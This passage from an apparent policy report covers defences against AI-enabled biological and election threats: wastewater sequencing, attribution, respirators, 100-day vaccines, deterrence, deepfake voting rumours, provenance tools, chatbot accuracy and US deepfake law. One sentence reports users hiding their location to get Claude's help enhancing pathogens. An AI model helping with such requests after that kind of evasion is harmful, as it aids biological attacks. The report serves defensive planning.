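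Laboratory tests could have told the two diseases apart, but the United States had very few. The only authorised test, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave invalid results because of contamination. Until late February 2020, federal rules also kept hospital and university laboratories from using their own tests on patients without emergency authorisation. South Korea had the same technology and found its first case on the same day as the United States, but it had emergency rules ready. Its public and private laboratories were soon running about 20,000 tests a day.

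Wastewater can give an earlier signal because infected people shed genetic material from the virus into the sewers. One sample covers a whole community, including people who never see a doctor. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Wastewater Surveillance Works* (2026) describes this monitoring as a way to find a pathogen before it spreads widely. For COVID-19, however, the measured lead over a surge in cases was only four to seven days. In the invented outbreak, detection would come one to two doublings earlier, when there were between a half and a third as many infections.

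| Source of the signal | US programme | Scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | CDC's BioSense | National network | Needs many people to fall ill first |
| Outdoor air | BioWatch | About 600 collectors in more than 30 jurisdictions | Looks for particular bioterrorism agents; results take 12 to 36 hours |
| Wastewater, known pathogens | National Wastewater Surveillance System | About 42% of the population | Mostly tests for pathogens chosen in advance |
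| Wastewater, all genetic material | CASPER, a research network | 27 sites | Few sites; expensive |
| International travellers | CDC's traveller programme | Thousands of people a week | Can miss outbreaks that begin at home |

The federal government spent about $500 million on the national wastewater surveillance system between 2021 and 2024, when it covered roughly 47% of the population. That is about $3 per person covered. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a more recent CDC figure of 42%. Extending the system would cost more per person, because each new site would serve a smaller community.

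Travellers can carry a virus between continents within days, so monitoring them could reveal an outbreak that started abroad. The CDC takes nasal swabs from travellers and collects wastewater. SecureBio's *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* suggests that wastewater from aircraft could be particularly cost-effective, largely because it contains fewer of the bacteria that live in sewers.

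### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

Most wastewater laboratories use PCR, which copies and detects a chosen piece of genetic material. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it only finds what the laboratory has chosen to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares them with known organisms and flags anything unexpected. The Center for Health Security (2026) at Johns Hopkins notes that sequencing may be able to find new and engineered pathogens. Sequencing has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, although its cost has fallen.

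The cost is high because a virus makes up a tiny share of what is in a sewer. The number of reads that come from it is roughly:

*virus reads* = *total reads* × *virus's share of the genetic material*

If one in 100 million reads came from the virus, a laboratory that made a billion reads could expect about ten from it. Early in an outbreak, the virus's share of reads should rise roughly in line with infections, so getting the same ten reads one doubling sooner would take twice as many reads in total. Detecting the invented outbreak 20 days, or five doublings, sooner would take 32 times as much sequencing. Each time the price of sequencing halves, the laboratory could detect the outbreak about four days sooner on the same budget.

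Viruses differ in how much genetic material reaches the sewers. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from four studies with infection data for a range of viruses to estimate how sensitive wastewater sequencing is and what it would cost.

CASPER, a coalition of university laboratories and SecureBio, has tried this across the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio reports a total of 1.3 trillion reads, more than half of all the wastewater data of this kind in a major public archive. If the two figures cover roughly the same samples, each sample averaged about a billion reads. Twenty-seven sites cannot give early warning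 of an outbreak in most American towns.

Much of CASPER's money comes from philanthropy. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's part of the project, has relied mainly on Open Philanthropy. The British government funds a similar effort by the UK Health Security Agency, which announced in 2025 that it was developing wastewater methods with money from a national security fund.

The US government already collects many suitable samples. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points to travellers' swabs, wastewater, and patients' samples that test negative for known pathogens. But the government lacks steady funding to sequence them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want untargeted sequencing at every US wastewater site within five years, paid for through long contracts and a dedicated trust fund.

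The trust fund is a response to a long pattern of public health funding rising sharply and then falling. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, reports that funding for state public health laboratories rose from about $20 million in 2001 to $200 million in 2003, after the anthrax letter attacks, and then fell to about $70 million by 2008. In 2025, the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion in grants for disease monitoring and laboratories. A court blocked the grant cuts in 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues.

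Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage includes sequencing human DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that laboratories remove human DNA as far as possible, and that the law bar police and insurers from using the data unless Congress expressly allows it. They warn that communities may refuse to take part without such limits.

### Tracing an outbreak to its source

Governments would also want to know whether an outbreak was natural, an accident or an attack. An attacker might strike again, and investigators would have a better chance of preventing that if they knew where the pathogen came from. To trace its origin, they need early samples, a record of how the disease spread, and reference data for comparison.

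Tracing a suspected attack or laboratory leak to its source has usually taken years. It took almost two decades to establish that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from a weapons laboratory. The FBI did not identify its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters until 2008. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

AI may help investigators trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Laboratories prefer certain genetic parts and certain ways of joining them, and a model can learn to recognise these preferences. In a 2020 competition, one system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small circles of DNA that researchers use routinely. That is accurate enough to give investigators a lead, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a country.

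The result may not hold for dangerous pathogens, since public collections contain little data from the high-security laboratories that study them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that a capable system would need 10 to 100 times as much data. FELIX, a US intelligence research programme, showed that the idea can work, but no agency has turned it into a regular service.

After years of accusations about biological weapons, even a correct finding from one country's intelligence agencies may not convince other governments. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* notes that in 2022 Russia accused the United States of funding military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington called absurd. The United Nations has had a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks since 1987, but governments have used it only three times, always for chemical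 weapons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to help pay for a permanent technical capacity to investigate biological cases.

### Protective equipment and clean air

A vaccine that arrived after 100 days could not contain the hypothetical outbreak by itself. Twenty-five doublings in that time would multiply infections by more than 33 million, so the disease would run out of people to infect before the vaccine arrived. Other measures have to slow the spread until a vaccine is ready.

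Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, can help protect people from an airborne disease before anyone has identified the pathogen. So can cleaner indoor air. A building can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate microbes. If the air in a room mixes well, doubling the rate at which these methods remove infectious particles halves their steady concentration. These methods give less protection to people standing close together, who can breathe in particles before the room air dilutes them, and almost none against a disease that spreads by touch.

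Partial measures can add up. In the invented outbreak, if infections pass from one person to the next every five days, each infected person infects about 2.4 others. Suppose that respirators prevent 40% of these infections and cleaner air prevents 30% of the rest:

2.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.0

Each infected person would then infect about one other, and the outbreak would stop growing. Neither measure would achieve this alone. The percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on how many people wore respirators properly and how much of the spread happened in buildings with clean air.

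During COVID-19, federal agencies had to use emergency economic powers to deal with shortages of masks and respirators. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that stockpiles aren't enough, and recommend reusable equipment, better management of shelf life, and factories in the United States and allied countries. Reusable respirators seem especially useful, because a nurse who already has one is still protected if deliveries stop.

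Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, warn that physical defences grow much more slowly than AI capabilities. This is a good reason to install air-cleaning equipment before an emergency, since nobody could refit a country's schools and hospitals in a few weeks. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack came.

### A vaccine within 100 days

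The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce tests, drugs and vaccines within about 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. Most of the work would have to happen before the outbreak. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for the main families of viruses, using methods such as mRNA that let them adapt a vaccine by changing its genetic instructions. Manufacturers would keep factories ready, and hospitals would maintain clinical trial networks.

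The outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, has tested how close the world is to this goal. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes a response that started much faster than the one to the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

| Step | Timing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Declaration of an international emergency | 12 days after the first report to the World Health Organization, compared with 138 days in West Africa |
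| CEPI's first contracts for vaccine development | Within two weeks |
| First volunteers in early-stage trials | 80 days after the first reported case |
| Start of an efficacy trial, with a vaccine for the related Ebola virus | 26 October, about 160 days after the declaration |
| First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joins that trial | 30 November, almost 200 days after the declaration |

By 30 November, the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The country still had no approved vaccine against the virus.

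Scientists had known about Bundibugyo for almost two decades, but companies have little reason to develop a vaccine they may never sell. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, describes in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026) a plan with CEPI to fund development and create a market for the finished vaccine. A pandemic that threatened rich countries would attract far more money, but researchers would have less to build on if the pathogen were new.

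Clinical trials take time because researchers have to compare enough people with and without the treatment. During COVID-19, the United States ran hundreds of small, overlapping trials, and at the peak, fewer than 1% of its hospitalised patients were in a randomised trial. Britain's RECOVERY trial took a median of eight days to get approval to enrol patients, compared with 115 days across European countries. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want large US hospitals to keep permanent trial staff and a new federal authority to choose which trials get priority.

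Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines in days and regulators authorised them within months, but manufacturing enough for the whole US population took much longer. The Belfer Center report proposes a reserve in which companies would commit perhaps 10% of their laboratory and factory capacity for emergencies, in return for guaranteed government business. The model is an agreement with airlines that has given the US military access to commercial aircraft since 1951. The government has activated it only three times, so such a reserve can last through decades of little use. But a vaccine factory is harder to redirect than an aircraft, because it may need new equipment and regulatory approval before it can switch products.

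Preparation on this scale costs far less than a pandemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) estimated that its most ambitious US programme would cost about $10 billion a year. The International Monetary Fund estimated the world's economic losses from COVID-19 at $13.8 trillion through 2024. If the programme lowered the yearly chance of a similar loss by 0.07 percentage points, the world as a whole would roughly break even. The commission's prediction that its plan would end the era of pandemic threats by 2030 is much harder to believe.

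### Where AI helps defenders

AI is most useful for reading data or proposing designs. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, thinks the United States could transform how it detects pathogens within two to three years by having AI models analyse billions of sequencing reads a day. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider AI the only practical way to handle so much data, but they want a person to review each alarm before officials make any major decision.

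AI could also design vaccines and drugs faster, but design is already one of the quickest steps. If a vaccine took 200 days, including ten for design, cutting the design time to one day would shorten the total by less than 5%. AI might save more time by identifying candidates that are likely to fail or by improving production. But it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster, and an efficacy trial still has to wait until enough people have been exposed to the disease.

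Edward You, who worked on biosecurity at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that how AI can contribute to solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats it poses. The evidence for his view is strongest in detection and attribution. Better AI will help much more with vaccines if governments also pay for factories and trial networks.

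### Would visible readiness deter an attacker?

The central claim of *Deterrence by Resilience* is that strong defences can prevent attacks as well as limit the damage. If potential attackers expect a quick response and a high chance of being identified, an attack looks less worthwhile. A simple model of this reasoning is that someone attacks only if:

*chance of success* × *value of success* > *expected cost of attacking*

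Detection, protective equipment and vaccines reduce what an attacker can expect to gain, while attribution makes punishment more likely. The argument that these measures deter attacks is convincing for a government that wants a military or political advantage and has a lot to lose. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports renewed Pentagon interest in adapting deterrence to biological threats, with a focus on timely detection and attribution.

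Deterrence is much weaker against people who want only destruction. They may not care about punishment, and an attack that kills fewer people than they hoped may still seem worthwhile. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, repeatedly tried and failed to use biological weapons, then released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The failures may have pushed the cult towards a different weapon, but they didn't deter it from attacking.

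*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five recent cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This looks like fear of being identified, but the users may simply have wanted access, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country.

A paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2022) is more cautious, treating deterrence as one way to delay an attack and covering detection and protective equipment separately. This seems the sounder basis for planning, because a respirator protects its wearer whatever the attacker's motives.

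Preparations also have to be in place before they can deter attackers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to publicise its ability to trace attacks, but they found in their inventory that the country has no nationwide system for quickly combining genetic, medical and intelligence data.

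## How can election offices and voters withstand deception?

An election office facing a false report about its own polling places already knows the truth, unlike a health agency facing a new disease, so its main problem is reaching voters in time. Preparation makes that easier. Experiments show that short warnings and fact-checks reduce belief in false claims, often for a week or more. Tools for checking whether a file is genuine are less dependable, and listeners now mistake real recordings for fakes more often than they did five years ago.

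### A fake message about closed polling places

Suppose a recording spreads through neighbourhood messaging groups on the morning of an election. In it, a voice that sounds like the county election director's says that a power failure has closed eight polling places, all of which are actually open, and that voters there should come back tomorrow.

Deceptions meant to keep minority citizens from voting are older than AI, and the Brennan Center describes at least 25 years of them in the United States. AI makes it easier to imitate a particular official and to tailor the message to a few streets. In 2024, Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a checklist on such "hyperlocal voter suppression".

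Much of the defence has to be in place before election day. Voters need one place to check election information, ideally a website with a .gov address, which only US government bodies can register. Other addresses are weak evidence of who runs a site. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reports that people registered about 1,300 web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026 alone. Many may be harmless, but voters can't tell from the name.

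The office also needs the phone numbers of people who can act within minutes, such as local radio editors, the police, neighbouring counties and the staff who handle election reports at the big platforms. In the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 89% of local officials planned to coordinate with at least one other agency before the midterms. Most of them planned to work with the police (80%), and 54% with state or local IT agencies. Rehearsing an invented incident can expose simple problems, such as only one employee knowing the password to the office's social media account.

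When the recording appears, staff should first phone the eight polling places, because reports of disruption are sometimes true. On 3 November 2026, a bomb threat briefly forced voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). Once staff confirm that all eight are open, they can publish a correction that names each one, gives its closing time and links to the official list. A general warning about misinformation would leave voters unsure whether to go. Staff don't have to wait for an analysis of the recording, because the polling places are open no matter who made it.

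DiMolfetta also reports that equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. When equipment has really failed, an election office should admit the fault and explain how people can still vote. A denial would be false and would make claims of interference look more credible.

### Paper ballots, audits and lost votes

After the vote, the office should keep the recording, a log of when it appeared, the polling places' opening records and any complaints from voters. Investigators would need these to trace the source, and a court would need them if a candidate challenged the result.

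Paper ballots let officials check the count without trusting the machines. America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a news site's running account of risks to the midterms, notes that Americans cast nearly every vote on paper and that every state audits its results. The methods vary, but a simple example shows why even a small audit can be informative. Suppose that the winner leads by four percentage points. Reversing that result would take switching at least 2% of the votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If machines had switched 2% of the votes, and auditors compared 200 randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' records, the chance of finding at least one error would be:

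1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

An audit can't recover the votes of people who believed the recording and stayed at home. To estimate how many there were, the office could compare turnout in the eight areas with turnout in similar areas that the recording didn't mention:

*estimated effect* = *change in turnout in the eight areas* − *change in similar areas*

If turnout fell by two percentage points in the eight areas and rose by one elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a loss of three points. With 16,000 registered voters in the eight areas, that is about 480 votes. The recording couldn't plausibly have changed a result decided by 5,000 votes, but it might have changed one decided by 200. The estimate would be rough, since a local contest or a road closure could also affect turnout.

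### What the technical tools can prove

Provenance data, hidden watermarks and detection software can help people judge a suspicious file. Provenance data records a file's origin and edits. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches the record to the file and adds a digital signature made with a secret key. Checking software can then identify the signer and should detect later changes.

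Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that a valid signature doesn't make the content true. An official could lie in a recording and then sign it.

A hidden watermark is a pattern that an AI generator adds to the picture or sound itself. People can't see or hear it, but matching software can find it, often even after someone has compressed or resized the file. Detection software doesn't need a watermark. Developers train it on real and fake examples to recognize traces that generators tend to leave, and it estimates how likely a new file is to be fake.

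| Tool | If the tool finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance data | A known signer vouched for the file, which should be unchanged since then | The file may be real or fake |
| Hidden watermark | The file probably came from a generator that adds this mark | Another generator may have made it, the mark may be gone, or the file may be real |
| Detection software | The file resembles known fakes | The file may be real, or a kind of fake the software doesn't recognise |

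Provenance data aren't yet reliable enough for a disputed election. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, concludes that the C2PA provenance standard doesn't meet its own security goals. Different checking tools sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same image. In one example, an image from a pilot project at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires offices to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that stops working within a year is a serious problem.

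Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, are more hopeful. Young and colleagues think that a signed record linked to a hidden watermark can give high-confidence results, because the watermark can lead back to the record if someone removes the record from the file. But only 20 of the 60 combinations of methods they modelled reached high confidence, The Decoder reports. The two teams agree that the public shouldn't treat these tools as proof that something happened.

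*VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that detection software is often the only tool left for a file with no mark or signature. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether the fake resembles its training examples. Young and colleagues estimate that company-owned detectors might be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. For audio, *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites research from 2022 in which detectors that were 99% accurate on a laboratory test had error rates above 50% on unfamiliar recordings. A high average accuracy can also be dangerous, because it leads people to believe the detector even when it makes one of its rare mistakes.

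The election office can handle the case of the closed polling places without these tools. They matter more for an invented scandal such as the Talarico video, because no public body can look up whether it happened.

### Missing provenance data

Many real files have no provenance data. Most existing photographs and recordings come from devices that don't add it, and some social media sites remove it when a user uploads a file. Missing provenance data is therefore very weak evidence that a file is fake.

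Suppose that 1,000 real recordings and 100 fakes circulate before an election, and that none of the fakes has valid provenance data. If 5% of the real recordings have them, 950 real recordings and all 100 fakes are without. The chance that a recording without provenance data is fake is then:

100 ÷ (950 + 100) ≈ 9.5%

This is barely higher than the 9.1% chance that any given recording in the collection is synthetic. If 99% of the real recordings had provenance data, only ten would lack it, and the chance that a recording without it is synthetic would rise to 91%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues more generally that people can treat missing provenance data as suspicious only if both real and synthetic files normally carry it.

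Until then, an election office that tells voters to distrust unsigned recordings would be asking them to reject most real ones, including copies of its own announcements shared on social media. It would do better to sign its announcements and post them on its website, where anyone can compare a copy with the original.

### Warnings, training and fact-checks

Election officials can also prepare voters for false claims, because many of them return at every election. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026) gave voters a list of these claims almost a month before the vote. Researchers call this prebunking, which means teaching people about a false claim or a common trick, and why it is wrong, before they encounter it.

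*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports a test of AI-written rebuttals to five common myths about the 2024 US election. The model wrote short rebuttals from a fixed template and official information, including for rumours it hadn't seen before. The rebuttals worked for at least a week, with no sign of a backlash. A county could use the same method to prepare messages about closed polling places, as long as an official checked them first.

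Warnings about general manipulation techniques have smaller effects. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), showed short videos about these techniques as YouTube adverts. In tests within a day of watching, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques.

Media-literacy training teaches people how to judge news for themselves. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, tested tips modelled on a Facebook campaign. The tips improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the American sample, but not among the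 highly educated Indians. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

A more interactive lesson isn't necessarily better. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a fact-checking chatbot that researchers tried in three countries, hoping it would teach people to check other claims themselves. In one conversation, the chatbot asked an American to describe a photograph of a 2020 parade in Ohio that supposedly showed Amish support for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The participant replied that it "was a good topic", which suggests that people can keep a conversation going without doing the exercise.

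Fact-checks correct a claim after people have heard it. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 of them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claims raised belief in them by less than 0.07 points.

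These results support sending specific messages close to election day. An effect that lasts a week is long enough for a warning sent in the final days, and a correction at noon can still help people who vote in the evening. But participants in an experiment usually see the correction, while many voters who hear a rumour in a private messaging group never will. The experiments also measured beliefs and judgements, not whether people who heard a false notice that their polling place had closed went on to vote.

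### Growing doubt about real recordings

The tips that Guess and colleagues tested also reduced people's trust in true headlines, though by less than in false ones. A campaign that only tells voters to be suspicious could reduce belief in lies and still leave voters worse informed. Researchers need to measure the effects on belief in both true and false information.

Listening tests suggest that people are already becoming too suspicious of real recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a test from 2021 with one from 2026, which collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people.

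| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recordings that listeners identified correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings that listeners identified correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Overall accuracy of detection software | 95.5% | 94.5% |

In a 2021 test, listeners called 27.3% of real recordings fake and were 2.7 times as likely to reject a fake as a real one. In a 2026 test, listeners rejected 35.9% of real recordings, and the ratio was only 2.0. A listener's sense that a recording is fake has therefore become weaker evidence. The tests used different people and different fakes, so the change may not come entirely from growing suspicion, but listeners clearly didn't become better judges.

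This doubt can help a politician deny a real recording, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals and then saw a politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but it mostly failed against video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so false denials may now work better against video.

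Young and colleagues think a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy technical defence against a claim that a real recording is fake. Journalists can use cameras that add a signature, but a bystander with an older phone usually can't add one. For unsigned recordings, other evidence matters more, such as witnesses, a second recording from another angle or the politician's schedule for that day.

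### Chatbots as a source of voting information

A voter who hears that a polling place has closed might ask a chatbot, but relatively few people used chatbots for election information in 2026. In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they had done so (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Most of these users wanted to know about candidates or issues. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, only 0.74% of 202,521 chatbot conversations concerned the midterms.

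Chatbots' answers have probably become more accurate since January 2024, when expert testers for the AI Democracy Projects (2024) rated half of the responses inaccurate. Recent results vary widely, and Kevin Greene's Princeton audit is among the more favourable. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) presents two rounds of tests by a group that works on election integrity, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a much harsher assessment by the company Forum AI.

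| Test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, late 2025 | Checkable factual errors | 6.9% of Google AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT answers |
| States United, early 2026 | Checkable factual errors | None in 402 answers |
| Forum AI, reported in May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, June 2026 | Answers both accurate and complete, in English | 71% |
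| Greene, reported by Bode and Groome in November 2026 | Accurate answers on when, where and how to vote, and who can | 92% to 95% for most |

The tests differ in their questions, models and standards. ISD marked an answer down if it left out a step that someone could lose their vote by missing, and it chose ten states because their rules were changing or disputed. About 12% of the English answers it tested were outdated or wrong, and two gave the wrong date for election day. States United found no false statements in its second round, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 89% of the time.

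AI models give worse answers to election questions in Spanish than in English. Greene found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. In ISD's tests, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. The gap already existed in 2024, when a test described in Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* found inaccurate information in 52% of Spanish answers, compared with 43% of English ones.

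Together, the Pew and ISD figures give a rough idea of the possible harm. If 8% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, about 1% of adults would have received a bad answer. The real share could be lower, because most users asked about other things, or higher, because some asked several questions. AI search summaries could also raise the share, since far more people see them.

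The best answer to a question about the closed polling places is a link to the official list. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88% of its answers about polling locations but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. Google's AI summaries mentioned one in every answer about polling locations until February 2026, when Google began replacing many election summaries with lists of links.

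The office should publish its correction as text on its website, where search tools can read it, and not only as an image on social media. Otherwise, chatbots may repeat the rumour for lack of another source, as some did with the Talarico accusation. ISD gives officials similar advice because the chatbots relied heavily on government sites when answering ordinary voting questions.

### What election officials lack

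Most of these preparations are cheap, but they take staff time, and many election offices have little to spare. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) polled 834 local officials in January and February. Four in five said their budgets would need to grow over the next five years to keep up with their work. Three-quarters had received nothing extra from their state or local government to make up for federal cuts to election security.

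Officials are also short of training and advice. In the same survey, 86% said security training would help them, and 83% said the same of guidance on new threats. The Brennan Center reports that broad majorities also wanted governments to provide rehearsals and help during an incident. An office that has never practised its response may spend the first hour working out who is allowed to issue a correction.

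Election officials are adopting AI faster than they are getting guidance on it. The share who use AI at work rose from 5% in 2024 to 16% in 2026, mostly for drafting social media posts and making graphics. Among officials, 46% want government guidance on using AI, and 63% worry that it will make their jobs harder or more dangerous. Bode and Groome report that the political scientist Lia Merivaki advises state and local officials to set their own rules, since no federal law covers AI in elections. A small county would probably find it easier to adopt a state's template than to write its own.

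## What can the law require of AI in elections?

In the United States, laws against lying to people about when, where or how to vote are much easier to defend in court than bans on deceptive deepfakes. A federal judge struck down California's ban in 2025, and in September 2026 another stopped Montana from enforcing a milder labelling law against a group that had sued. The European Union relies on labels, duties for large platforms and public information about political adverts. South Korea bans realistic election deepfakes outright for 90 days before a vote. Courts can also cancel an election, but European standards allow this only when violations put the result in serious doubt.

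### Five kinds of rule

| What the rule does | Example | Main requirement | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans deceptive content | Minnesota's deepfake law | Nobody may knowingly share a realistic fake of a person, without consent, to hurt a candidate or influence a coming election | 90 days in jail and $1,000 for a simple first offence; five years for a repeat | In force, with court challenges |
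| Requires labels | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Publishers disclose deepfakes; AI companies mark their systems' output | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| Requires platforms to act | California's AB 2655 | Large platforms remove or label fakes that users report near an election | Court order to comply | A judge struck it down in 2025; California appealed |
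| Regulates political adverts | EU Regulation 2024/900 | Adverts show who paid for them and whether they target particular groups | 6% of annual turnover | In force since October 2025 |
| Punishes fraud and intimidation by any means | US law on conspiracies against rights | People may not agree to stop others from exercising a right, such as voting | Ten years in prison in most cases | In force |

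Congress has passed no law on AI in election campaigns, but more than 30 states had done so by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these states only require a disclaimer. Some, including Maryland and Texas, prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters, and others let people sue over the use of their face or voice. In most states the candidate shown can go to court, but in Maryland only the state can. A campaign that advertises in several states therefore has to follow several sets of rules. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the lawyer Matthew Shapanka sees no consensus emerging among the states.

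Two federal agencies have applied older laws to part of the problem. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. That September, the Federal Election Commission decided against writing new rules for AI. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology.

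### Why California lost

California passed two laws in September 2024. One of them, AB 2839, let people sue social media users who shared "materially deceptive" AI content about an election (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'*, 2025). The main restriction covered the 120 days before a vote. Satirists could still post deepfakes if they labeled them.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) permanently blocked AB 2839 on 29 August 2025. Judge John Mendez reasoned as follows:

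1. The law restricted speech because of its content. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to such laws, so the state must have a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means available.
2. Protecting elections is a compelling reason. California had pointed to the fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire, AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* notes.
3. The law didn't fit the established exceptions for fraud and defamation, which states may punish.
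4. California had a less restrictive option. In his preliminary order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, from October 2024, Mendez had already named it as counter-speech, which means answering a false message with a true one.

The last step is the most open to dispute. Fact-checks help only the people who see them, and a candidate has little time to answer a video that appears the night before an election. Counter-speech works much better against a fake that circulates for weeks.

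California's AB 2839 exempted labelled satire, but the label was part of the problem because it forced comedians to announce their jokes. Mendez found that the law both censored speech and compelled it. Wiley attributes the defeats of this law and a similar one in Hawaii to missing exemptions for satire, which is too simple an explanation for California. A legislature that wants to protect satire would have to exempt it without requiring a label, and some people trying to deceive voters would then claim to be joking.

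AB 2655 failed because it conflicted with federal law. It would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, a platform isn't treated as the publisher of what its users post, and Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) is based on this conflict, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the law also violated free speech. California appealed, and X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site Babylon Bee have asked the appeals court to keep the law blocked, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake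 Law*.

Only Congress could amend Section 230 to allow a law like AB 2655, and a federal law would still have to pass the free-speech test. Section 230 protects platforms from liability only for information that someone else provides, so it is a weaker defence for a company whose own chatbot invents a scandal.

### Minnesota's law survives for now

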